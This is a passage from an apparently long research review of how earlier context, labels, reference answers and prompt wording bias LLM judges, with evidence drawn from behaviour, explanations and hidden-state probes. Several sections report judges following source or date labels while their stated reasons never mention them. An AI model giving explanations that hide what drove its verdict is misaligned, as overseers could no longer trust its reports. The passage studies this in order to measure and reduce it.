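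Lengthening the history from 5 turns to 50 made no difference. The study tested no shorter histories, so the effect may be complete after one turn. Temkit also placed five negative turns at the start, at the end or throughout a 50-turn conversation whose other turns were evenly split. Scores on the code questions were nearly identical, at −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38. The paper concludes that any five biased turns are enough. However, 50 evenly split turns with no biased turns added gave the same two models scores of −0.30 and −0.45 on those items, so the five negative turns may have contributed nothing.

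Most of the shift comes from having judged other items rather than from the length of the conversation. When Temkit instead filled the history with 50 factual questions, such as the capital of France, GPT-4.1 Nano's score shrank from −0.30 to −0.05 and Llama 3.2 3B's from −0.45 to −0.18.

Larger models moved slightly less. Among OpenAI's models, d was −0.34 for GPT-4.1 Nano and −0.17 for GPT-5.2. The scores for Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were too close to rank, at −0.22, −0.18 and −0.17. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved more than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash (−0.27 against −0.18), but daily quotas cut both runs short. Qwen3 4B had a significant positive score of +0.19. Temkit calls it contrarian, although by the study's own definition it conformed to its history.

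About 7% of responses, mostly from Qwen3 30B and Opus 4.6, contained no clear "yes" or "no". Depending on which answers these responses would have given, the overall d could be anywhere from about −0.03 to −0.32, so it is clearer that a shift exists than how large it is.

In the main experiment, Temkit wrote the histories. In a smaller one, three models judged all 21 items of a task in one conversation, so the history was their own. The average score was near zero when the items were sorted from good to bad and −0.116 when good and bad items were interleaved. This fits poorly with the paper's advice to interleave items when a fresh context for each is too expensive.

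### Documents judged after highly relevant ones

Scholer and colleagues had already found this kind of contrast in document search in 2013. People who had just rated irrelevant documents rated later ones more generously, an effect known as threshold priming. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) were the first to report it for LLM judges, in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*.

Chen and colleagues used ten search queries for which human assessors had rated passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (an exact answer). Each batch began with four or eight passages that were all rated 3 or all rated 0, and ended with four or eight test passages rated 2. The test passages were identical in both versions of the batch. The judge read the whole batch in one prompt and scored each passage. They ran 20 trials per query with each of four models.

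The table shows how much lower the test passages scored after highly relevant passages than after irrelevant ones, averaged over the ten queries from the published results for each. A negative number means they scored higher after the highly relevant passages.

| Judge | 4 earlier, 4 tested | 4 earlier, 8 tested | 8 earlier, 8 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
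| Llama 2 13B | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.39 | 0.02 | −0.05 |

(The paper refers to the same OpenAI model as both GPT-4 and GPT-4o.)

These differences are large for a scale with only four values. For the query about the life cycle of a flea, GPT-4 gave the same kind of passage 0.88 on average after four excellent passages and 1.74 after four irrelevant ones. The effect varies by query, and for one about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, GPT-4's scores shifted slightly in the opposite direction in the two shorter batches.

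The effect disappeared for Llama 2 70B as the batches grew, and in the longest ones the model scored the test passages slightly higher after good passages (p = 0.049). Chen and colleagues suggest that this could be anchoring, in which a high score for one document raises the score of the next. That is plausible, because a judge that writes its scores in order has just written a row of 3s or 0s when it reaches the test passages. The experiment can't confirm this, because the earlier passages and the judge's scores for them always change together. The judge also never scored the test passages alone, so we don't know whether good neighbours lowered the scores or bad ones raised them.

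Chen, Fang and colleagues (December 2025) repeated the batch design with newer queries, from 2021 and 2022, on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They added test passages of relevance 1 and a fourth combination of batch lengths, for eight configurations in all. They measured priming as the absolute difference between the average scores after good and after bad passages, which doesn't distinguish a contrast from a reversal like Llama 2 70B's. The published results count how often a personality prompt made this difference smaller than the default prompt did. Asking for low neuroticism, for example, did so in six of the eight configurations for each model. The counts don't show how large the priming was under the default prompt, so the 2024 figures are the better measurement of its size, though they come from models that are now several generations old.

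### Past outcomes and past facts

In both of these designs, the verdicts match the quality of the earlier items, so a bad item always comes with a "no" or a low score. Separating the effect of the verdicts from that of the items requires changing each while holding the other fixed. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with refund and claim requests.

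The model read a policy, three past cases and one new request, then approved or denied the request. The main set has 65 requests under paraphrases of nine public policies, including those of Steam, Airbnb and Best Buy. All were close calls that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved in some trial runs and denied in others. The past cases were copies of the new request with a few details changed, which made either all three approvable under the policy or all three deniable. Yao and colleagues then recorded all three cases as approved, recorded all three as denied, or left the decisions out.

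In one example, a customer wants a refund for a game bought 9 days ago and played for 3 hours, after an update removed a feature that the store had advertised. Steam's policy guarantees refunds only under 2 hours of play and leaves other requests to discretion. DeepSeek approved the request in none of six runs when shown three similar cases marked as denied, and in all six when the same cases were marked as approved.

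These are DeepSeek's approval rates over the 65 requests, with 390 decisions in each cell. Without any past cases it approved 55.1%.

| Recorded decision on the past cases | Past facts support approval | Past facts support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Denied | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions from denied to approved raised approval by 41.7 points on average. This assimilation also appeared in GPT-5.6 Luna (32.7 points) and, on a separate set of invented policies, in Claude Haiku 5.5 (30.9 points). The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With no decisions shown, approval was lower after approvable past cases than after deniable ones, by 26.2 points for DeepSeek and 21.0 points for Luna.

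The recorded decisions probably influence the judge because they come from cases almost identical to the one it faces, and a judge trying to treat like cases alike would follow them. When Yao and colleagues swapped in the near-copies made for a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions on DeepSeek dropped from 42.7 points to 9.0, with an interval that reached zero. A mechanical tendency to repeat the last word on the page would not depend on how similar the cases are.

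The facts have the opposite effect because they supply a comparison. Next to three customers who played for less than 2 hours, one who played for 3 hours stands out as over the limit. Most of the effect came from the approvable cases, which lowered approval by 22.3 points compared with a database lookup that returned nothing. The deniable cases raised it by 6.7 points, which could be chance. Unlike the outcomes, the facts kept most of their effect (22.3 points) when the cases came from another request.

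Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. The judge may infer from the approvable cases what the request lacks, which can be a sensible way to read precedents, or good cases may simply raise its standard. They could not separate the two explanations, but they did check whether the push corrected the model's decisions. Three human annotators decided 39 of the requests from the policy alone. The push was 24.6 points on the requests the annotators would approve, where it moved the model away from the human answer, and 23.3 points on those they would deny.

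The two effects seem to work in different ways. A line that says "approved" adds no information about the current request, so it probably moves the verdict directly, much as a claim about expert opinion does. It could also change the judge's assessment of the request, since a past approval can show how loosely the organisation reads a discretionary rule. In the Steam example, the model's stated reason was that the missing feature counted as valid grounds, as it had in the similar cases. The facts-only cases contain no verdict to repeat, and a judge that treated them as a hint to approve would have moved towards approval. Their effect therefore seems to come from a less favourable view of the request or a higher bar for approval, and a single yes/no answer can't show which.

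The opposing effects also help explain why ordinary histories give such mixed results. When past cases carry the decisions their facts deserve, the pull and the push partly cancel. With near-copies, the pull is stronger, as DeepSeek approved 44.1% of requests after correctly approved cases and 28.7% after correctly denied ones. With another request's cases, the published averages imply that the push is stronger by about 7 points. A batch of assorted code or search results is more like the second situation, and AMEL (on its own definition) and most of the threshold-priming results show contrast.

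Yao and colleagues tested the conversational version on 32 of the requests. DeepSeek first decided three clear-cut cases, all correctly, and then decided the request in the same conversation. Its approval rate was 9.4 percentage points lower after three approvals than after three denials. This is again a contrast effect, but the result is weak because the interval, −26.8 to +5.4, includes zero.

All the requests in the main set were borderline. On a separate set of 72 mostly clear-cut cases, which used another request's cases as precedents, switching the recorded decisions changed approval by only 4.0 points.

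### What a shared history does to a choice between two responses

None of these experiments has a judge choose between two responses, so we have to work out the effect on a preference. In the earlier example, A is worth 4.2, B is worth 3.6 and the sensitivity is 2, so the judge prefers A with probability 0.77.

When a judge compares two responses in one prompt, strong earlier items should make both look worse. A shift that affects both rarely changes which one the judge prefers, so contrast is less of a threat to pairwise verdicts than the single-item figures suggest.

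That protection disappears when a pipeline scores the responses separately, in different batches, and picks the higher score. Suppose A is scored among strong answers, which lower its score by 0.4, and B among weak ones, which raise its score by 0.4. A now has 3.8 and B has 4.0, and the probability of preferring A falls to 0.40. If the judge instead scores A and then B in the same conversation, A becomes part of the history for B. Contrast would widen the gap, because B looks worse after a better answer, while assimilation to A's score would narrow it.

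If a judge has answered "A" in nine of its last ten pairwise comparisons, a pull towards its earlier verdicts would favour whichever response comes first, whatever it contains. This is the direct route, because it pushes on the verdict. With a push of 0.5 in log-odds, our judge would choose the better response with a probability of 0.85 when it comes first and 0.67 when it comes second. Showing every pair in both orders would expose the push. The bias is harder to remove in a tournament, where the same response may appear in several comparisons. If the judge has just seen a response lose, that verdict is attached to the response rather than its position, so swapping the order would not remove its effect.

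No published study seems to have tested whether a judge's earlier pairwise verdicts change its next one. The nearest setup is what Jayarao and colleagues describe as in-context examples, in which the judge sees sample pairs with correct labels before the pair it has to decide. Those labels are meant to teach the task. Measuring whether they also pull the judge's preference would require varying which side wins in the sample pairs.

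An experiment could test whether a run of identical verdicts sways the judge without using any false verdicts. One history would contain ten earlier pairs with the better response first, so that every correct answer is "A". The other would swap the two responses in each pair, so that every correct answer is "B". Both histories would contain the same texts and equally accurate judgments, and only the letters and the order would differ. Any change in the next verdict, beyond the variation between repeated runs, would come from the run of letters. To test the content instead, one could keep the letters the same and use pairs with a clear winner in one history and close pairs in the other, since after a series of easy decisions a judge might treat a small difference between two good answers as no difference.

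## What judges' explanations and internal activity show about the route

Many judges explain their verdicts, and the explanation seems the easiest place to find out how an anchor worked. If a judge chose B because the prompt claimed that most people prefer it, its explanation could mention that claim. Experiments on whether judges mention such influences mostly used labels about who wrote a response or when.

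### Verdicts that follow a label the explanation omits

The judges in *The Silent Judge*, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, had to give a short reason with each verdict. They compared 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. Besides swapping the date labels described earlier, the paper also swapped labels that attributed each text to an expert, a human, an LLM or an unknown source.

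GPT-4o chose the first of two ELI5 answers 72% of the time when that answer was labelled 2025 and 42% when it was labelled 1950. It chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer was labelled as an expert's and the second as of unknown origin, and 44% when the labels were swapped. Gemini chose the first of two stories 83% of the time when that story was labelled human and the second LLM, and 61% when the labels were swapped. Several other differences were only 3 to 7 percentage points, which is hard to tell from chance with 100 pairs.

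The paper defines its shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but calculates the net change, which is the difference between two percentages. A difference of 30 points means that at least 30 verdicts in 100 changed, and more did if some moved away from the newer label.

The published results cover 3,400 verdicts across 34 combinations of judge, texts and labels. The judges justified every verdict by qualities such as clarity, fluency or completeness, and no explanation mentioned a label.

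*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows its results for date and education labels on the stories. "Shift" is the change in preference, in percentage points, towards the story labelled as newer or as written by an educated author, and "named" is the share of explanations that mention the label.

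| Judge | Date, shift | Date, named | Education, shift | Education, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

The date labels reversed at least 71% of Claude-3-Haiku's verdicts. In each case, the judge justified choosing one story and then justified choosing the other, though the texts had not changed, and it never mentioned the dates.

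The paper's title overstates how often judges leave these labels out of their explanations, though. On ELI5, Gemma-3 named the date in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 in 57%, and Qwen3 named the author's education in 76%. Both judges still followed the date, with verdicts shifting by 37 points for Gemma-3 and 32 for Qwen3. Llama3-70B's verdicts also shifted by 37 points, but its explanations never named the date. Qwen3 mentioned ethnicity labels in 46% of explanations and Gemma-3 in 25%, yet their verdicts moved by only 3 points and 0 points. Some of these cases may be explanations that mention a label only to set it aside, which would still count as naming it. Whether a judge mentions a label is therefore a poor guide to whether the label affected its verdict.

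### How far the result carries over to anchors

Source and date labels describe where a response came from, unlike the anchors in earlier sections, which supply a correct answer, a score or a verdict on which response is better. In both cases, though, a judge can change its verdict because of a line in the prompt and leave that line out of its explanation, so reading the explanations is an unreliable way to check for an anchor.

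The rates at which judges named the labels probably don't apply to other cues in the prompt. A prompt with a reference answer usually instructs the judge to use it, which gives the judge a reason to mention it. When Lee and colleagues swapped the references, GPT-4o explicitly disputed them, and DeepSeek cited the similar past cases when it approved the Steam refund. Earlier scores and majority claims fall between labels and reference answers, because prompts often include them without saying what they are for.

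The label prompts also discouraged the judge from mentioning the labels. They instructed it to consider correctness and clarity, so citing a date would have meant admitting that it used another criterion. The judge had to give its choice before its reason, so the reason was written to support that choice and can't have influenced it. A judge that reasons before deciding might mention labels more often, but these studies didn't test that.

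### Explanations that change while the verdict stays the same

Tapwal and colleagues, who looked at the explanations more closely, tested a placebo as well as the true and swapped labels described earlier. The placebo was a credible-looking badge that carries no information. Three of the five judges (Gemma, Mistral and Zephyr) scored about 1.00 on the label-following measure under the placebo when they gave a direct verdict. It is unclear what these judges were following, because the published formula defines a favoured answer only for the true and swapped labels.

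To study the explanations separately from the verdicts, Tapwal and colleagues took the cases in which a judge gave the same verdict with and without labels. They converted each explanation to an embedding vector and calculated

distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

The distance is 0 for identical explanations and 1 for explanations whose vectors point in opposite directions. The researchers report distances of about 0.75 to 0.81 for all five judges and conclude that the judges substantially rewrote their explanations even when their verdicts had not changed.

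Those values are implausibly large for distances. A distance of 0.75 means a cosine similarity of −0.5, and two English explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should be far more alike than that. The paper also defines the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, and the published values may be that share. In its tests with padded or more confident summaries, the distances are a more plausible 0.08 to 0.28. Even a real change in wording should be compared with a baseline, because adding any text to a prompt can lead a model to phrase the same reasons differently.

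A second measure is how often the explanation's embedding is closer to a description of the label that the prompt favours than to a description of the other label. This happened about 43% of the time for Mistral-7B, 25% to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 10% or less for the other three judges. Tapwal and colleagues treat the higher figures as a sign that judges fit their reasons to the label. But explanations with no connection to the labels could score anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on which description resembles ordinary praise of a summary. The placebo produced similar figures for the more susceptible judges, which also suggests that the measure isn't detecting the content of the labels. Applying it to the explanations written without labels would show how much of each figure the labels caused.

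### What silence implies about the route

An explanation that leaves out the anchor looks like evidence for the direct route, in which the anchor pushes the judge to choose B and the judge then makes up reasons that B is better. Tapwal and colleagues call this rationalisation.

But the anchor could instead change the judge's assessment. In the earlier example, the judge rates A at 4.2 and B at 3.6, and then a label raises its assessment of B to 4.5. If the judge explains its choice by writing that B is clearer and more complete, it reports its assessment accurately and leaves out only why the assessment is so high, which it may have no way of reporting. A judge that still rates A at 4.2 and B at 3.6, but is pushed towards choosing B, could write the same explanation.

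Explanations that name the anchor are almost as ambiguous. A judge that writes "The newer response reflects more current information" may have assessed that response as better, or it may have chosen on the date alone and used this explanation as an excuse.

A claim about the text is more useful because a reader can check it, for example whether B covers a point that A misses. In the bread example, GPT-4-Turbo credited one answer with details from the other, so its explanation can't have come from a careful reading of both. An experimenter could count such errors with and without the anchor. More errors with the anchor would show that it makes the explanations less accurate, although a judge with a distorted assessment might also misdescribe the texts.

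### A direction in the hidden state

The probabilities that GPT-4.1 gave to each score digit, described earlier, show only the last step before a score. With open-weight models, researchers can also examine earlier steps. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every word or word fragment. The model's next word depends on the hidden state at the final position.

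In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used these states to study judges that score one answer at a time from 1 to 10. (This is a different group from the Xu and colleagues who modelled elaborate wording.) Using 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks, they tested seven kinds of irrelevant cue on seven judges. The cue most like a stated verdict was a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful, or that 87% had found it unhelpful.

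The unhelpful note lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 1.56 points on average, from a baseline of 5.84. The helpful note also lowered them, by about 0.46 points according to the results published for each benchmark, so the judge did not simply move towards the stated opinion. A statement that the answer had been carefully revised raised scores by about 0.78 points, so the judge did not penalise every added line either.

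Xu and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, with and without each cue, in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B judges. For each kind of cue, they summarised the differences as a single direction, using only cases in which the score change met a two-point threshold. Adding that direction at one layer to the hidden state of a clean answer produced biased scores. Subtracting it from the state of a biased answer returned the score to near its original level. A random change of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect.

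They conclude that the direction is sufficient to control the biased score, but don't claim that the cue normally acts through it. It is also unclear whether the direction represents "this answer is poor", which would be the assessment route, or "write a low number", which would be the direct one. They fitted it to cases with large score changes, so the fit would pick up either.

Replacing a cue's direction with one fitted to a different cue produced an effect only 40% to 50% as large. If every direction simply lowered the number, they would have been interchangeable. But the substituted directions still had 2.8 to 4.5 times the effect of a random one, so the fitted directions may share a component that does lower the number.

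For the unhelpful reviewers' note, the researchers intervened at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B, the last or second-to-last of its 32 layers. A change there leaves the model almost no further computation in which to reassess the answer. The intervention shows that a change near the output can shift the score, but the note itself may have taken effect in much earlier layers.

A classifier using the hidden states separated answers that had a negative cue from those that didn't, with an AUC of about 0.97 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Predicting whether the cue would lower the score was harder, with an AUC of 0.82 on three benchmarks not used for fitting. The hidden states evidently encode many cues that don't change the score, so detecting an anchor there doesn't show that it affected the judgment.

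### What "82% indirect" measures

A component of the network, such as an attention head (which carries information from one position in the text to another), adds its output to the hidden state. That output can affect the verdict directly, when the final layer uses it, or indirectly, when later components compute something from it. The 82% indirect effect that Mukherjee and Sitaram found for position and length bias is the share that travels through later components.

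Either route could produce a high indirect share. Suppose the prompt states that B is better and the judge repeats this without reconsidering the responses. This is the direct route, but the effect is mostly indirect in the network, because an attention head has to carry the statement to the position where the judge writes its verdict, and later layers have to turn it into a letter. Conversely, a changed assessment of B could stay in the hidden state until the final layer reads it, which would count as direct in the network.

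Mukherjee and Sitaram use the figure to explain why a common shortcut fails. The shortcut ranks components by how much they contribute directly to the output, but that ranking correlated at only 0.31 with the effects of removing the components.

Their other interventions give a little more evidence about the routes. Disabling the attention heads most responsible for position bias reduced it by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Removing a direction associated with length changed the length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, but the judges agreed with human labels no more often than before. If length had only shifted verdicts that were otherwise sound, removing the bias should have improved that agreement. This is some evidence against a purely direct effect of length, though the result depends on how often the longer answer was the worse one.

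One result on LLMBar-Adversarial, a benchmark whose worse responses are superficially appealing, seems to favour the direct route. The verdicts of 50 judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, while a small classifier, or probe, trained on the same judges' hidden states reached 84.6%. Length alone predicts 79.9% of the labels, so the fairer figure is the probe's 68.6% with the influence of length and eight other surface features removed. With shuffled labels, the probe reached 50.7%. The hidden states therefore contain information about quality that the verdicts don't reflect.

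We would expect to see that if a judge assessed the responses well and something then pushed its verdict the wrong way. But the probe was trained on human labels, so it may pick out information that the judge never combined into an assessment. Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims: that the information is present in the hidden state, that changing the state changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information to decide. Their experiments support the first two but leave the third open.

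They also describe concurrent work by Feldhus and colleagues, who traced the computation of judges from three model families and found a set of components shared across judging tasks. These components feed a separate, more fragile branch for each output format. If this holds up, the two routes can be roughly located inside the model, since an anchor could act on the shared components or only on a branch. The published analysis covers output formats, and nobody seems to have repeated it with an anchor.

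### Where in the network anchoring acts

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) uses anchoring in a sense closer to the psychological one, but its models estimated quantities and did not act as judges. In 60 questions, the model first said whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than a given figure, and then estimated it. In 40 others, the prompt opened with an irrelevant number, such as the one on which a slot machine had stopped.

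The 11 models showed anchoring on 22% to 61% of the questions, depending on the model, and the two reasoning models had the lowest shares. For the two-step questions, Huang and colleagues divided the gap between the typical answers after a high and a low figure by the gap between the two figures. The result was 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with roughly 0.4 to 0.6 in experiments with people. The researchers chose questions that models were unlikely to know the answers to, so these are not rates for ordinary questions.

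They then copied hidden states between runs of the model to see where the anchor took effect. It did so mainly in the early layers, and the anchor's words mattered less than expected. They describe anchoring as shallow and suggest that more balanced context or more reasoning could dilute it.

This seems inconsistent with two other studies, but the three used different tasks and looked for different things. Xu and colleagues found that their bias directions became clearer with depth. Mukherjee and Sitaram looked for the point at which the verdict could be changed, which may come well after an anchor has entered the computation. They could first change a pairwise verdict by editing the hidden state about 58% of the way through the network, while verdicts on single answers scored against a rubric formed at 90% to 100% of the depth.

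The layer at which an anchor acts does not show its route either. An anchor that acts in an early layer could change how every later layer assesses the responses, or the model could carry it forward to the verdict without changing the assessment. Estimation questions can't distinguish these routes, because they include no responses to assess and the model's estimate is also its output.

### An observation that would separate the routes

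The evidence still lacks a measurement of how the judge assesses each response while the anchor is in the prompt, taken from something other than its verdict or explanation. As in the earlier test with written scores, if the assessment still favours A after the judge has switched to B, that points to the direct route. If it now favours B, restoring the original assessment should restore the verdict for A.

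With an open-weight judge, an experimenter could train a probe on prompts without anchors to predict the judge's own scores for A and B, which avoids the problem with human labels. The experimenter would then add the anchor, read the probe at the position where the judge gives its verdict, and edit the hidden state along the probe's directions to restore the earlier readings.

The anchor's position helps identify the route. These models process text from left to right, so an anchor placed after the responses can't affect the hidden states at the words of the responses. The reading at the end of each response is therefore unaffected by the anchor, and any change must arise later, when the judge uses those states to decide. An anchor placed before the responses can affect how the judge processes them from the start.

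At the position of the verdict, the probe might be detecting which response the judge is about to choose. The experimenter could check this on pairs without an anchor in which the judge scores one response higher but chooses the other. If the probe's output matches the choice in those pairs, the probe can't be used to find the route.

For a closed model, the nearest substitute is to keep the anchor present and ask the judge specific questions about the quality of each response, without requesting a verdict. Examples are whether a calculation is correct or which points a summary covers. The database migration at the start came close to this, but it involved only one finding about one run. A list of findings for both responses would show whether the anchor had changed what the judge found in them.

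## How rubrics and prompt wording change the pull

The easiest way to deal with an anchor is to add an instruction to the judge's prompt. A warning to ignore an earlier score should weaken the direct route, because it can stop the judge from copying a number or a verdict. It should do less about the assessment route, since a judge that has read an answer as a failed draft may see more faults in it. Asking the judge to reason first, or to write down its evidence, should also weaken the direct route by tying the verdict to an assessment. But an added instruction can also change the scores a judge gives when there is no anchor, so a change in scores doesn't by itself show that the instruction reduced the anchor's pull.

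### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two added instructions on the GPT-4.1 summary probe described earlier. The first was to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata, and it ended "Metadata MUST NOT influence your judgment." The second was to analyse each rubric criterion separately, with evidence from the answer, and to base the score only on that analysis. For each prompt they made 100 calls without metadata and 100 at each of four earlier scores (1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9).

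| Prompt | Score without metadata | Score with metadata | Shift | Slope per point of earlier score | Tokens per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | 0.267 | 515 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 0.506 | 606 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 | 546 |

Someone who looked only at the scores with metadata would conclude that the warning worked. It raised them by 0.23, which is more than half of the original drop, and brought the average above the pass mark of 4.0. But it also raised the scores without metadata by 0.26, even though those prompts contained no metadata to ignore. The fair comparison is

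change in the pull = (shift with the remedy) − (shift without the remedy)

where each shift is the anchored score minus the unanchored score under the same prompt. For the warning, this gives −0.457 + 0.429, or about −0.03, so the pull was no smaller than before.

With the warning, GPT-4.1 stopped using the number but still marked the summary down when metadata was present, much like the fixed-penalty judge in the earlier example of scored pairs. If only the better response carried a failing score, a penalty of 0.457 would cut the probability of preferring it from 0.77 to 0.57.

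Step-by-step analysis had the opposite effect, nearly doubling the slope. On a straight-line fit, GPT-4.1 gave the summary about 3.1 after an earlier score of 1.0 and 4.5 after one of 3.9, compared with 3.4 and 4.2 under the original prompt. The average score with metadata hardly changed (3.825 against 3.817), so the larger total shift comes entirely from the higher score without metadata. It's not clear why the analysis made the judge rely more on the earlier score, but a low one may prompt it to look for a fault under every criterion. The analysis was also short, adding about 51 tokens to the output, and some of it may have come after the score it was supposed to inform, because the required output format put the score before the rationale.

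These results come from one judge and one text. The intervals are narrow (−0.479 to −0.435 for the warning) because they measure variation across repeated calls on that text, not across different summaries.

### The same instructions on compliance labels

The warning did better on the 441 marketing messages, where the anchor was a wrong label instead of a low score. Kapetanovic and colleagues ran all three prompts on the messages the original classifier had labelled correctly and those it had labelled incorrectly. The figures are the share that GPT-4.1 labelled correctly.

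| Prompt | Classifier was right, no label shown | Classifier was right, wrong label shown | Classifier was wrong, no label shown | Classifier was wrong, its label shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.3% | 68.5% | 21.6% | 11.3% |
| Step-by-step analysis | 68.0% | 62.6% | 36.9% | 22.5% |
| Warning | 74.4% | 74.4% | 29.7% | 22.5% |

The warning removed the 7.8-point loss on messages that the classifier had labelled correctly. The estimated remaining change is zero, with an interval of −5.0 to +4.6 points, so a modest loss is still possible, but the improvement over the original prompt is reasonably well supported (7.8 points, interval 1.8 to 13.7). The zero is a net result, because GPT-4.1 switched from the correct label to the wrong label in the prompt on seven messages and from wrong to right on at least seven others.

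The warning helped less on the messages the classifier had got wrong. Showing GPT-4.1 the classifier's label lowered its correction rate by 7.2 points with the warning and 10.4 points without it. The scores with the label shown are misleading here too. GPT-4.1 corrected 22.5% of the errors with either the warning or the step-by-step analysis, but this was 14.4 points below its baseline with the analysis and 7.2 points below its baseline with the warning.

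With the two groups combined, wrong labels lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 48.8% to 39.7% with the original prompt, from 52.4% to 42.4% with the analysis, and from 51.9% to 48.3% with the warning. The analysis made GPT-4.1 more accurate in general but did not reduce the effect of wrong labels.

A warning may mainly stop the judge from using the content of the metadata, which would explain the contrast between the two tasks. A label names an answer that the judge can copy. On these messages, saying only that the message was a revision had almost no effect, so little effect was left once the judge stopped copying the label. On the summary, the metadata lowered the score whatever number it contained, and the warning didn't remove that effect. This explanation rests on two experiments with one judge, and Kapetanovic and colleagues don't recommend either instruction for general use.

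### Instructions for a reference the judge disbelieves

A wrong reference raises a different problem, because the developer may want the judge to follow the anchor more closely. Lee and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt on GPT-4o, which often rejected an answer that matched a swapped reference:

- The direct instruction warns that the gold target may differ from the judge's own knowledge and forbids it from using outside knowledge to override the target.
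- The worked examples use one question, about the best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup, with three different gold targets. In each case the answer that matches the target counts as correct.
- Step-by-step reasoning has the judge write up to five bullet points before its grade.
- The majority vote takes the most common grade from several reasoned answers.

The table shows the reference-polarity accuracy gap, which is the accuracy lost when the swapped reference replaces the original. Smaller gaps mean closer adherence to whichever reference is in the prompt.| Question set and swap | Standard prompt | Direct instruction | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning with majority vote |
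|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, random | 37.3 | 22.5 | 33.3 | 40.3 | 42.7 |
| SciQ, random | 48.7 | 34.1 | 49.2 | 66.2 | 65.4 |
| PopQA, random | 27.1 | 18.5 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 16.7 |
| FreshQA, random | 32.8 | 21.5 | 28.4 | 35.0 | 39.6 |
| NQ-Open, plausible | 13.0 | 11.2 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| SciQ, plausible | 22.0 | 20.2 | 26.6 | 17.8 | 11.8 |
| PopQA, plausible | 10.9 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
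| FreshQA, plausible | 8.4 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The direct instruction closed 30% to 40% of the gap for random swaps but less than 2 points of the gap for plausible ones. The worked examples made results for plausible swaps slightly worse on all four question sets, which is odd because the examples demonstrate exactly the desired behaviour.

Reasoning helped with every plausible swap and hurt with random swaps on three of the four question sets. One random swap changed the number of University of California schools from 10 to 126. A judge that reasons in writing will produce the real number, which contradicts the reference, and reject the answer that repeats the reference. As described earlier, GPT-4o appealed to outside knowledge in all 50 of the failed cases that the researchers read. A plausible wrong reference, such as "glaciers" for what Iceland is made up of, is less obviously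 wrong, so the judge's reasoning is more likely to compare the answer with the reference.

PopQA is the exception. Reasoning narrowed its gap for random swaps from 27.1 to 15.7 points. Lee and colleagues note that most PopQA questions are "who" questions, so a random replacement is still a person and the pairing still makes sense. This makes random swaps in PopQA closer to plausible swaps, which fits the explanation above.

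Reasoning made GPT-4o a worse judge on SciQ if the judge is supposed to follow the reference, but a better one if it is supposed to report the truth. Its gap of 66.2 points means that its accuracy with swapped references was at most 33.8%. Unless it often chose "not attempted", it must have accepted the true answer at least 32 points more often than the answer that matched the reference. With the standard prompt, it had rejected both about equally often. Reasoning therefore moved it from rejecting both answers towards grading by what it believed to be true.

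Taking a majority vote removes the variation between repeated answers but not a bias they share. It widened the gap for random swaps on three question sets and narrowed it for all four sets of plausible swaps, mostly by strengthening the effect the reasoning already had.

Lee and colleagues calculate each gap by subtracting two accuracies measured with the same prompt, so each gap has its own baseline. However, they publish only the gaps for the modified prompts, so a prompt that lowered accuracy equally with both references would look harmless. They didn't combine the direct instruction with reasoning, though doing so might have kept the judge's knowledge out of the written steps. Changing the whole grading prompt can matter as much as adding to it. With a prompt that Kamalloo and colleagues used in 2023, GPT-4o's gap on SciQ rose to 74.3 points for random swaps and 44.0 for plausible ones.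 GPT-5's gap was already small with the standard prompt, so there is much less to reduce.

### The layout of the rubric

A rubric determines how the judge turns an assessment into a score, although it isn't an anchor. Li and colleagues reversed or shuffled the usual 1-to-5 order of the score descriptions, or replaced the numbers with letter grades (E to A) or Roman numerals (i to v), without changing the descriptions' text. The judge scored one response at a time, with no reference in the prompt. The table shows how many of the scores for 2,780 BiGGen Bench responses changed.

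| Judge | Reversed order | Shuffled order | Letter grades | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% |
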